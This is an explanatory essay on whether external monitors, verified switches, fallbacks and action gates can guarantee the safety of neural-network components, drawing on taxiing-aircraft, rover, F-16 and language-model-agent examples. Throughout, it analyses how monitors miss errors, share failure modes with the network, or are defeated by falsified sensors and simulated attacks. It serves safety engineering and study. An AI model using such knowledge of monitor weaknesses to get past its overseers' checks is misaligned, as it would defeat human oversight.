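# Can an external statistical monitor guarantee the safety of a learned component?

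## What a safety guarantee says and what a monitor does

A learned component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Learned components now interpret camera images for cars and aircraft and run software agents, and in some of these uses a mistake can injure people. They are also hard to certify. Aviation authorities accept conventional software partly because its makers can trace the code back to requirements and show that it does nothing else. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a conference talk from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) observed that nothing in a learned component's source code traces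 back to design intent, and that neither test-coverage measures nor formal proof could yet make up for this.

Engineers therefore often leave the network as it is and put a monitor outside it, a separate mechanism that watches the network or its surroundings while the system runs. When something looks wrong, the monitor raises an alarm and a simpler action or controller, called the fallback, takes over. The idea is older than the current interest in neural networks. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) mentions aeroplanes in which simple monitors check complex subsystems, and heart pacemakers in which a purely hardware core backs up more complicated firmware.

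Whether such an arrangement guarantees safety depends on what "guarantee" means, and engineers use that word or similar ones for several different things.

### The taxiing aircraft

Most of the argument can be made with one simple example that researchers have studied for years. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a small single-engine aeroplane, rolls down a runway at 5 metres a second with a camera on its right wing. A neural network called TaxiNet takes each image and estimates the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance from the runway centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and that line. A short handwritten formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing has also demonstrated an experimental machine-learning taxi system on a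 real Caravan, in a joint project with the European aviation regulator.

The harm to avoid is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft leaves the runway sideways. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how a controller malfunction or an obscured centreline marking can make the aircraft drift beyond its permitted offset, which may lead to an excursion. Researchers define failure at different points in this sequence. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. Other studies count only a departure from the runway as failure, at 6 or 10 metres. A guarantee has to be tied to one of these definitions and does not automatically apply to the others.

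Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, added a monitor to this aircraft in a flight simulator. They trained the estimating network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, then tested it in changing weather. In 20 simulated runs without a monitor, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately became inaccurate, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. Their monitor uses a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images like those in the training set. Each new image gets an anomaly score that measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds it. When the score is high enough, the aircraft brakes to a stop.

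### Four claims that sound alike

Deterministic code gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A trained network with frozen weights is normally deterministic. If it estimates from an image that an aircraft is 2 metres from the centreline when the true distance is 6 metres, it will make the same error every time it gets that image. Determinism makes software easier to test and debug, but it has no bearing on whether the output is safe.

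A deterministic guarantee is a claim that a stated harm occurs on no run that satisfies the stated assumptions. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) set out to verify such a claim, that the Cessna will not leave the runway. A single excursion within the assumptions would refute it. Nobody can list every image that a wing camera might take, so the paper replaces the camera with a generative model, a network that produces runway images. A proof obtained this way assumes that the network can produce any image the camera takes, and does not cover real images outside that range.

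Safety guarantees generally depend on a model in this way. The research programme known as "guaranteed safe AI" includes this dependence in its definition. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a verifier that checks a system against a safety specification, relative to a model of the world, and the result may be a probability.

A probabilistic guarantee is a claim that the harm occurs at no more than a given rate when cases come from a stated distribution. *SAVER* (2024) tested such a claim for a taxiing aircraft that started 5 metres off the centreline and 10 degrees off course, with random noise on the camera image. The aircraft had to be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres with a probability of at least 90%, and it did not meet that requirement. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) examined the probability that the aircraft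 ever reaches an error state.

A rate of this kind describes a population of runs. It bounds the risk of a particular run, such as one on a wet runway at dusk, only if the population consists of runs like that one. Bengio addresses this gap in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, where he describes safety tests as spot checks and proposes estimating the risk of each query or answer separately. His long-term goal is a probabilistic guarantee that would apply in every context.

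An assessor's confidence is a degree of belief that the assumptions behind a guarantee are true. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish uncertainty "in the world" from uncertainty "about the world". For example, even someone who knows that a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, and further study will not help. If they don't know whether the coin is fair, they have an additional doubt, which they can reduce by tossing it repeatedly and counting the results. Similarly, even if we knew that the runway monitor misses exactly 5% of dangerous errors, we could not predict whether it would miss the next one, which is uncertainty in the world. Doubt about whether the true figure is 5%, or would be 15% in snow, is uncertainty about the world, and more data or better analysis can reduce it.

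"We are 99% sure that it is safe" may mean that one run in a hundred fails. It may also mean that the speaker sees a 1% chance that a proof rests on a false assumption, in which case every run could be dangerous. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates these meanings by treating confidence as a subjective probability. On this reading, an assessor who is 95% confident that the assurance work succeeded sees a 5% chance that the system still contains faults.

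Within its assumptions, a deterministic guarantee removes uncertainty due to chance, but it does not reduce uncertainty due to our incomplete knowledge of the world. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a proof of correctness is always relative to a specification, which may contain a mistake.

### The parts of a monitored system

A monitored system has four parts. The learned component produces an estimate or a command. The monitor computes some quantity while the system runs and raises an alarm or stays silent. A switch determines which command reaches the steering and the brakes. The fallback supplies the safe command after an alarm. In a design called runtime assurance, engineers verify every part except the learned component, so that the verified parts limit what it can do.

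In Cofer's demonstration on a taxiing aircraft, the switch had three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops. Cofer also lists what a monitor can read, and the kind of guarantee that results depends heavily on this choice.

| What the monitor reads | What it can check on the taxiing aircraft |
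|---|---|
| The component's inputs | Whether the camera image lies in a region where the network performs poorly |
| Its internal activations | Whether the pattern inside the network is one that goes with errors or low confidence |
| Its outputs | Whether the estimated position is out of bounds or inconsistent |
| The physical state of the system | Whether the aircraft itself is too near the runway edge |

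Only the last row concerns the hazard directly. A monitor that receives the aircraft's position can compare it with the runway edge, and an engineer can calculate how much room the aircraft needs to brake. The other three rows provide evidence about the network, and someone still has to establish how that evidence relates to an excursion.

But a monitor that reads the physical state needs a trustworthy source for it. In Cofer's design, one monitor used GPS velocity, another found the centreline with conventional image processing, and a third integrated accelerations from inertial sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that a safety check is useless if it relies on a faulty picture of the world. An aircraft on a surveyed runway can get its picture from conventional instruments, but a self-driving car that must recognise pedestrians usually cannot, so its monitor may need a learned component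 too.

### What a threshold settles

Many proposed monitors read the network's internal activations. They compute a latent statistic, a single number such as the distance between the current activations and those from training, and raise an alarm when the number passes a fixed threshold. Since the computation is deterministic, it is tempting to call the protection deterministic too. Two statements need to be kept apart here:

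- If the score is above the threshold, the alarm sounds.
- If the network is making a dangerous error, the score is above the threshold.

An engineer can prove that a monitor follows its rule by inspecting a few lines of code. Safety requires that the rule detect the network's mistakes, which depends on how the network's activations happen to relate to those mistakes. In practice, the evidence for that relation comes from examples, so it supports a claim about how often the monitor detects mistakes.

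An experiment on a neighbouring task shows that a monitor can work as designed and still miss most errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor recorded the values in a late layer of the network for its correct detections in training and enclosed them in boxes. At run time it rejected any detection whose values fell outside every box. On 2,212 test images, the network was wrong about 20% of the time by a strict measure of overlap. The monitor caught errors on 4.0% of the images and missed them on 16.2%. It also rejected correct detections on 6.6% of the images. It therefore missed about four in five errors, and most of its alarms were false. The code did what it was designed to do on every image, but the monitor's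 scores did not correlate well enough with the network's errors. Other latent statistics may do better, but how much better would also have to be tested.

Sinha and colleagues make the same point theoretically, with two theorems about one controller. The controller always keeps a plan in reserve that would bring the aircraft safely to a stop, and it tolerates estimation errors of up to 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in position. Under the first theorem, the aircraft never breaks its limits if a safe plan exists at the start and the errors stay within that tolerance at every step before the alarm. This guarantee is deterministic, but it assumes that no fault is missed. The second theorem replaces that assumption with an actual monitor, whose threshold they set from recorded runs. The aircraft then stays within its limits with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen risk tolerance,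 less a correction for the small number of recorded faults and another for any difference between the recorded runs and later ones. The controller and the fallback are the same in both theorems, so the second guarantee is probabilistic only because the monitor can miss a fault.

### Misses, false alarms and an accounting rule

A miss is a dangerous error on which the monitor raises no alarm. A false alarm is one raised while the component is behaving safely. A monitor that always sounds the alarm never misses anything, as Sinha and colleagues note, but it would keep the aircraft from completing a flight. A figure for misses therefore means little without one for false alarms. Dario and colleagues report both, as Residual Hazard and Availability Cost. They combined their box monitor with two others, one that checked the aircraft's position and attitude and one that checked simple image properties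 such as brightness. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the network's errors but wrongly rejected 31% of all images, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system.

Misses are not the only way for a monitored system to fail. The alarm may sound and the fallback may still not prevent the harm. For one run, a simple rule covers both:

> Probability of harm ≤ probability of (dangerous error and no alarm) + probability of (dangerous error, alarm, and the fallback fails or comes too late)

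Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on 1 run in 1,000, the monitor misses 5% of these errors, and the fallback fails on 1% of the alarms it answers. In 100,000 runs, the network makes 100 dangerous errors. The monitor misses 5 and catches 95, and the fallback fails on about 1 of those 95. That leaves about 6 harmful runs, compared with 100 without the monitor.

For a deterministic claim, the total would have to be zero. That requires either that the network make no dangerous errors, which makes the monitor unnecessary, or that the miss rate and the fallback's failure rate both be zero. With a perfect monitor and the same fallback, about 1 run in 100,000 still ends in harm; with a perfect fallback and the same monitor, 5 do. The zeros also have to come from an argument that covers every run within the assumptions, because a long series of tests without a miss is consistent with both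 a zero miss rate and a small one.

The rule holds only if "dangerous error" includes every error of the component that can lead to the harm, which is harder to ensure than it looks. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, compared TaxiNet's estimation errors with what then happened to the aircraft. The rest of the system corrected for a large error from some positions, but from others a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. If "dangerous error" meant only a large estimation error, a monitor that caught every one would still fail to prevent some runway excursions.

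The same study shows why the fallback needs its own term. A detector trained to recognise images that lead to an excursion caught about 99% of them across five simulated runways, and each alarm reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres a second. The share of starting positions and conditions from which the aircraft left the runway fell from about 26% to about 15%, a reduction of 42%. That is a real gain, but far smaller than a 99% detection rate might suggest. One possible reason is that the fallback slows the aircraft too gradually. From 5 metres a second, a full stop takes 500 alarms, or 20 seconds at the system's 25 images a second, and an aircraft that starts close to the edge and points towards it will leave the runway before then. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern for cars. In all 30 failed runs it analysed, the fallback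 had come on but had not been enough to prevent the failure.

Timing also affects what counts as a miss. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) requires an alert at least a quarter of a second before failure, and counts a run without one as a miss even if an alarm sounds later. The rule above instead puts late rescues in the fallback's term. Either convention works, provided that each late alarm enters the sum once and nobody compares miss rates across conventions. At 25 images a second, a run of 20 seconds contains 500 images, so false alarms can stop a large share of runs even when the rate per image looks small.

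The rule also leaves out harm that the protection itself causes. An aircraft that brakes unnecessarily on an active runway is an obstacle to the next one, and Cofer includes keeping unnecessary stops rare among the safety requirements. Where a needless fallback can do damage, the rule needs a separate term for false alarms.

The figure of 6 in 100,000 is valid only if the assumptions behind it hold. Littlewood and Rushby suggest including an assessor's doubt about them in the calculation. If C is the assessor's probability that something fundamental is wrong, such as the safety requirement itself, and D is the failure probability of the design if nothing is, then the overall failure probability is C + (1 − C) × D. This assumes, pessimistically, that a fundamental flaw always leads to failure. With D at 6 in 100,000 and C at 1 in 100,000, the total is about 7 in 100,000. With C at 1 in 1,000,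 it is about 106 in 100,000, nearly all of it from C. For a deterministic guarantee, D is zero, so the total is C. Littlewood and Rushby say that assessors in Britain commonly reject any claimed failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, whatever the system, on the ground that some such doubt always remains.

### Five views and four questions

Engineers and researchers draw different conclusions from this analysis. Some hold that a deterministic guarantee is achievable if the monitor reads the physical state, the switch and the fallback are simple enough to verify, and the alarm always comes early enough for the fallback to work. The proof then makes no assumptions about the network, so the guarantee holds whatever the network outputs. Others prefer to limit the actions available to the component. A software agent without permission to delete a file cannot delete it, whatever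 it outputs, so this protection does not depend on a timely alarm.

A third group accepts that the monitor will miss some failures and tries to bound how often. They set the alarm threshold from recorded examples and, where no proof is available, offer a figure with stated conditions. Sceptics of all three approaches argue that no external monitor can rule out every failure, because some harmful behaviour will pass any check made from outside the component or will be of a kind the designers did not think to specify. Some safety engineers think it is a mistake to look for one decisive barrier, and would instead combine several imperfect ones that fail for different reasons.

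Much of the disagreement is about four questions, and the answer to each affects a number in the rule. The first is whether a network's internal statistics reveal its dangerous errors. If they do so only loosely, a latent monitor's miss rate stays high wherever the threshold is set. The second is how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate, and whether it holds in deployment. The 5% in the example might have been measured on clear mornings and might not hold in other weather. The third is whether the monitor and the component fail together. The relevant miss rate is the one on runs where the network goes wrong, and rain that makes the network fail may also make the monitor miss the failure. The fourth is whether there is a safe action and enough time to take it. Stopping is usually possible for a taxiing aircraft but not for one in flight.

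## The view that a verified switch and fallback give a deterministic guarantee

Runtime-assurance engineers assume that the network may output any command at any moment. If the monitor, switch and fallback can bring the vehicle to safety from every state the network can put it in, a network fault may waste time or fuel but cannot cause the harm these safeguards are meant to prevent.

The approach also saves work. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. A team could retrain its network every week and keep the same proof. Hobbs and colleagues expect runtime assurance to increase confidence in a system's safety, but they do not offer it as a substitute for having some confidence in the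 main controller.

### From Simplex to runtime assurance

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues presented in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software in a running system. New software may contain bugs that testing missed, so a trusted controller remains available to take over. Sha summarized the principle in the title of his 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

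*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the traditional Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may have bugs, runs the system in normal conditions. Engineers certify in advance a baseline controller that keeps the system inside a safe region and a decision module that reads the system's state. If the system could leave the safe region before the next update, the decision module hands control to the baseline controller. In this report's terms, the baseline controller is the fallback, and the decision module combines the monitor and the switch.

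The safe region has to be smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. The switch therefore has to keep the system inside the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep it safe. This set depends on the fallback as well as the vehicle, and better brakes make it larger.

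Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, reduced the safety argument to three conditions and proved with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, that they are sufficient:

1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's check passes or the system is in a state that the fallback can handle.
2. While the learned controller is in command, the system stays safe until the monitor's next reading. If the check fails at that reading, the system is still in a state that the fallback can handle.
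3. From any such state, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

Only the second condition involves the learned controller, and engineers can often meet that condition while knowing very little about the controller. Slagel and colleagues studied a vehicle accelerating towards a wall, and assumed only that the controller's acceleration never exceeds a fixed limit. While constructing the proof, they found they also had to limit the time between the monitor's readings, because the vehicle keeps moving between them.

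In a system with several controllers, a safe fallback for each one may not be enough. Phan and colleagues studied a small rover that must never run out of power. When the battery runs low, its mission planner's fallback sends it back to the last charging station. This works only if the rover gets there within an energy budget, which the navigation fallback guarantees but the advanced navigation controller does not. The navigation software therefore has to switch to its fallback whenever the planner does. They proved that, with this rule, the rover never runs out of power or hits a stationary obstacle.

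### The Black-Box Simplex theorem

Traditional Simplex needs a fallback proved safe in advance. Engineers can calculate one for systems with linear equations and limits, but have no direct method for other systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking the fallback's plans while the system runs. Neither the main controller nor the fallback then needs a proof, and both can be neural networks.

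The switch always holds one stored plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At every time step, the following happens:

1. The learned controller outputs a command.
2. A second controller, also unverified, builds a plan that begins with that command and then leads to safety, for example by braking to a stop.
3. The switch uses a model of the vehicle to predict what the plan would do. If the plan is permanently safe, the switch stores it in place of the old one. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the switch keeps the old plan.
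4. The vehicle carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the switch keeps the remainder for the next step.

A plan is permanently safe if the vehicle stays within its limits at every step of the plan and forever afterwards while repeating the plan's last command. This must hold for every disturbance the model allows, such as a gust of wind. For a taxiing aircraft, the last command could be to hold the brakes.

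The theorem guarantees that the system stays within its limits at every step, whatever the two controllers output, provided the switch starts with a permanently safe plan and never accepts one that isn't.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe at some step. The switch either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan, so the vehicle's next command comes from a permanently safe plan. That command takes the vehicle to a state within its limits. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, because the check covered every disturbance that could have occurred on the way, so the next step also begins with a permanently safe plan. Since the first step does too, every step does. The proof does not depend on how either controller chooses its commands, so it holds for any outputs, including malicious ones.

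A switch could satisfy this theorem by rejecting every new plan, which would leave the aircraft parked. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, that the learned controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves some permanently safe plan available, the second controller always finds such a plan, and the switch accepts every permanently safe plan. Mistakes in the second controller, or a switch that rejects permanently safe plans, reduce performance but not safety.

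Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle. When neural networks flew the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With the switch in place, the aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart and fell into a pattern like a roundabout. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, but Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a safe plan for a group of fixed-wing aircraft could end with them flying in non-intersecting circles.

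### What the proof assumes: a stopping-distance example

A simple calculation shows which facts about the world such a proof depends on. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres a second towards a parked fuel truck. The fallback slows it at 2 metres per second squared. The brakes take hold half a second after the reading that triggers the switch, and the aircraft's speed stays constant until then. The measured position may be wrong by up to 1 metre.

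> Distance needed = braking + delay + position error = 10² ÷ (2 × 2) + 10 × 0.5 + 1 = 25 + 5 + 1 = 31 metres

The switch must therefore act while the measured distance to the truck is at least 31 metres. If it does, the aircraft stops in time.

Every number in this calculation is a premise. The table below changes one premise at a time and gives the switching distance each change would require. The last column gives the speed at which the aircraft could hit the truck if the switching distance stayed at 31 metres.

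| Premise | What is true instead | Distance needed | Worst impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics: constant speed during the delay | The network accelerates at 2 m/s² | 36.5 m | 4.7 m/s |
| Delay: 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 36 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Braking: 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s², on a wet surface | 39.3 m | 5 m/s |
| Sensor error: at most 1 metre | Up to 10 metres | 40 m | 6 m/s |
| Fallback: brakes when the switch acts | It does not brake | No distance is enough | 10 m/s |

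The premise about dynamics is easy to overlook. A guarantee that holds "whatever the network outputs" must allow for full throttle in the half second before the brakes take hold. A proof that assumes constant speed therefore assumes something about the network. Engineers can remove that assumption by using the aircraft's maximum acceleration, as Slagel and colleagues did for their vehicle. A maximum of 2 metres per second squared would add 5.5 metres to the distance.

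The calculation also assumes that the truck stays where it is, the sensors detect it, the fallback's code is correct, and its brakes work. The monitor's computer must also keep running when the network's software crashes or gets stuck in a loop, which is why Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting the unverified controllers on separate hardware.

Hobbs and colleagues state that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model. The usual remedy is to prove safety for a range of conditions. If braking might be between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second squared, engineers use 1.5 and set the switching distance at 39.3 metres. This extends the guarantee to wet surfaces but causes more unnecessary stops. The guarantee still does not cover ice if ice reduces braking below 1.5.

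Runtime-assurance engineers can reasonably defend the length of this list. Mehmood and colleagues note that conventional control theory also needs an accurate model, and they do not consider the requirement overly burdensome. Engineers have long experience of measuring braking performance and computation delays, and can add a margin to each. The proof replaces a question about a network that nobody can fully analyse with several questions about ordinary machinery. I think this is real progress, but only if the system that measures position is ordinary machinery too.

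### When a network supplies the position

The 1 metre of position error is a conventional premise if the measurement comes from an instrument with a well-understood specification. If it comes from a network that interprets camera images, engineers have to estimate the error from test images. They might find that the error stayed below 1 metre on 99.9% of them. At 25 images a second, that means a larger error every 40 seconds on average. Many isolated errors would do no harm, because the next image corrects them. But a shadow or a snow-covered centreline can affect hundreds of images in a row.

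The theorem is still correct in this case. If the error stays within 1 metre, the aircraft stops in time. But the premise now holds only with some probability, so the guarantee for the whole system is probabilistic. Verifying the switch and the fallback more thoroughly cannot change this. An attacker who falsifies the sensor readings can also make the premise false.

Engineers can train the network to estimate its own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that attaches an uncertainty to each runway feature it detects. Its training assumes that errors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. If such a network outputs a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, the Gaussian assumption implies that the error exceeds 1 metre about 6 times in 100,000. That figure depends on the far tails of the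 curve, where test data are scarcest and an unusual shadow could make large errors much more common.

The problem also arises in newer designs that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and some robots. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose surrounding such models with a Simplex layer, but acknowledge that uncertainty in perception inevitably carries over into the description of the world that the rest of the system uses. They want each perception component to state its error bounds and the conditions under which they hold, and to report "unknown" when those conditions fail. This makes the premise visible and easier to check, although the bounds would still often be statistical.

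For some tasks, nobody can write down what the monitor should check. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, contrasts an autopilot that must stay inside a fixed boundary, which a monitor can check, with a classifier that must recognise a Persian cat. No precise specification of a Persian cat exists, so the monitor has nothing to compare the classifier's answer with. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by defining the hazard so that the monitor does not have to recognise objects. A vehicle that brakes for any solid object within 31 metres does not need to distinguish a pedestrian from a bin, but it will brake for some objects it could safely have passed.

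### Trials on taxiing aircraft

In Cofer's taxiing demonstration, the system got the aircraft's position from GPS by default, from conventional image processing when GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and from inertial sensors when it had neither, so it did not depend on the camera network for position. The team generated the software that chooses between monitors, and the software that decides when to slow or stop, from formal specifications with a proof of correctness.

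To test the arrangement, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. A statistical monitor also checks whether the current images resemble the training data, but it only helps decide when the network may resume after a slowdown or stop. If it is wrong, a faulty network may return to control too early, but the other monitors can still intervene to keep the aircraft on the runway.

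Cofer presents individual runs, not a failure rate, so the demonstration shows that the design is feasible and can handle these particular defects. He also says it is an open question whether engineers can always find monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. On a surveyed runway with GPS, they probably can. The image-processing monitor is a harder case because its accuracy also depends on light and paint.

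NASA researchers took a more statistical approach to a similar system. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu simulated runs from many starting positions and headings. Almost none stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40, and all stayed within 50. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann used the same kind of analysis to set the monitor's rules. The network had learned from images taken at 9 a.m., and its success rate fell after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's own shadow appeared on the runway. One rule therefore restricts the system to between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. Another switches to a second network when dirt covers a part of the lens that matters more to the first network.

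These rules probably prevent many failures, but they do not support a deterministic guarantee. Most of the thresholds come from simulated runs, which can show where failures are common but not that they never happen elsewhere. Some rules also depend on the network they are supposed to check. One raises an alarm if the aircraft is near the right edge and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds, but it uses the network's own estimates of position and heading. If the network places the aircraft near the centreline when it is at the edge, the rule does not raise an alarm. The design includes GPS as an additional source, but He and Schumann do not treat its measurements as verified.

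### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two physical systems in which the learned controller and the safety software run on the same chip, kept apart by a program called a hypervisor. This separation protects the monitor if the learned controller's software fails or is taken over by an attacker.

In one system, a neural network balances a pendulum upright. The monitor calculates an index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. The index is 0 at perfect balance and reaches 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set, where a simple conventional controller takes over as the fallback. Control returns to the network when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard enough, the network began to lose control of it, and the fallback restored its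 balance.

The theory behind this monitor is strong, but Nesti and colleagues left out one of its requirements. The monitor should check the predicted next state as well as the current one, because a bad command could move the pendulum out of the recoverable set in a single step. They omitted the prediction because computing time was short, their estimate of the set was conservative, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% to look for states that the monitor would wrongly classify as recoverable. They found none, and note that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. Their evidence for the built system is therefore partly empirical, even though the design could in principle support a proof. The slowest measured cycle also came close to the 4-millisecond deadline, at 3.98 milliseconds.

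The other system is a rover that drives along a corridor. Its monitor uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and ignores the camera. As the rover nears an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and then stops it. Nesti and colleagues set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. In one test, the rover drove towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres a second, and the limits prevented a collision. In another, someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover in the bends, and it still completed the course.

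The side limits show how an assumption about the learned component can re-enter the safety argument unnoticed. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so cautious side limits would have caused many unnecessary stops. Nesti and colleagues made them smaller, partly because the network's output could not exceed 1 metre a second. The simulated attack removed that restriction. The rover did not crash, but the safety argument for its sides covered only speeds up to 1 metre a second.

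### A system already in service

The US Air Force has used the same principle on F-16 fighters since the autumn of 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System monitors the aircraft's flight and, when a crash into the ground is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. The student could not respond to cockpit warnings or an instructor's radio calls. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

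An unconscious pilot is a good stand-in for a network that has failed completely, because the fallback worked without any action from the pilot or any explanation of what had gone wrong. The case shows that a fallback can save a fast aircraft in an emergency, but a single rescue does not establish how often the system would fail. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the ground does not move, no network has to recognise it, and one manoeuvre is usually the right response. Many uses of learned components lack these advantages, and in some of them even a correct alarm would come too late.

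### What aviation standards accept

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published in 2021 by the international standards organisation ASTM, gives this approach a recognised form. An ASTM committee wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that developers cannot certify by traditional methods. Its worked examples include a ground-collision system and a machine-learning autopilot. It is also meant to let developers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

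Under F3269, a safety assessment determines how rigorously developers must assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. Developers must also turn the practice into specific requirements for their aircraft, then verify and validate them. F3269 therefore gives them a design and a list of obligations, which include justifying the premises in the stopping-distance example.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives runtime protection a more limited role. He and Schumann quote two objectives from its 2021 guidance, under which an applicant should determine whether the evidence about the learning process and the system's explainability is sufficient or whether "safety risk mitigation" is necessary, and then provide any that is. A monitor with a fallback is one possible mitigation. It can compensate for gaps in the evidence about a network, but under these objectives an applicant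 cannot skip that evidence altogether, which the purest form of the runtime-assurance argument would allow.

EASA is still developing its rules for AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists its second guidance document, from March 2024, detailed specifications proposed in November 2025, and a third guidance document proposed in June 2026. The June proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. In the conference paper, EASA asks for assurance in proportion to the risk and to how far people rely on the AI system. It also asks for evidence that the training data are representative and that the system performs reliably within its declared operating conditions, although a verified switch was supposed to make such evidence about the network unnecessary.

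## The view that limiting the permitted actions gives a deterministic guarantee

A software agent is a language model connected to tools such as a file system, an email account or a payment service. The model only produces text, and ordinary software, usually called an agent framework, reads that text and carries out the requests in it. Some researchers therefore base the guarantee on the framework. If every request has to pass a gate, and a proof shows that the gate lets through only permitted actions, the agent cannot cause a forbidden effect, whatever the model outputs. This guarantee does not require a latent statistic or an estimate of how often the model goes wrong.

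This is easier than protecting an aircraft in one respect, because the system usually needs no fallback beyond blocking the action. If a gate blocks a command to delete a file, the file stays where it is. An aircraft keeps moving after the switch rejects a command, so it needs a fallback that can bring it to a stop. The hard parts are specifying what the gate should block and making sure that nothing bypasses it.

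### What a gate can enforce

Security researchers worked out the limits of such gates long before language-model agents existed. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if three things are true of it:

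1. Whether a run breaks the policy depends on that run alone, and not on what the program might have done in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every violation shows at a definite point, after a finite number of steps.

Policies of this kind are called safety properties, and they require that some bad thing never happens. In Schneider's example, a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor halts the program when it tries to send a message.

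A monitor cannot enforce a rule that every customer who pays receives the service. The seller might still deliver at any moment after the payment, so no finite record of events proves a violation. The monitor can block every action except delivery, but it cannot force the seller to deliver.

When a rule sets a deadline, a violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot always prevent it. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot prevent this violation because it is caused by the passage of time, which the monitor cannot stop.

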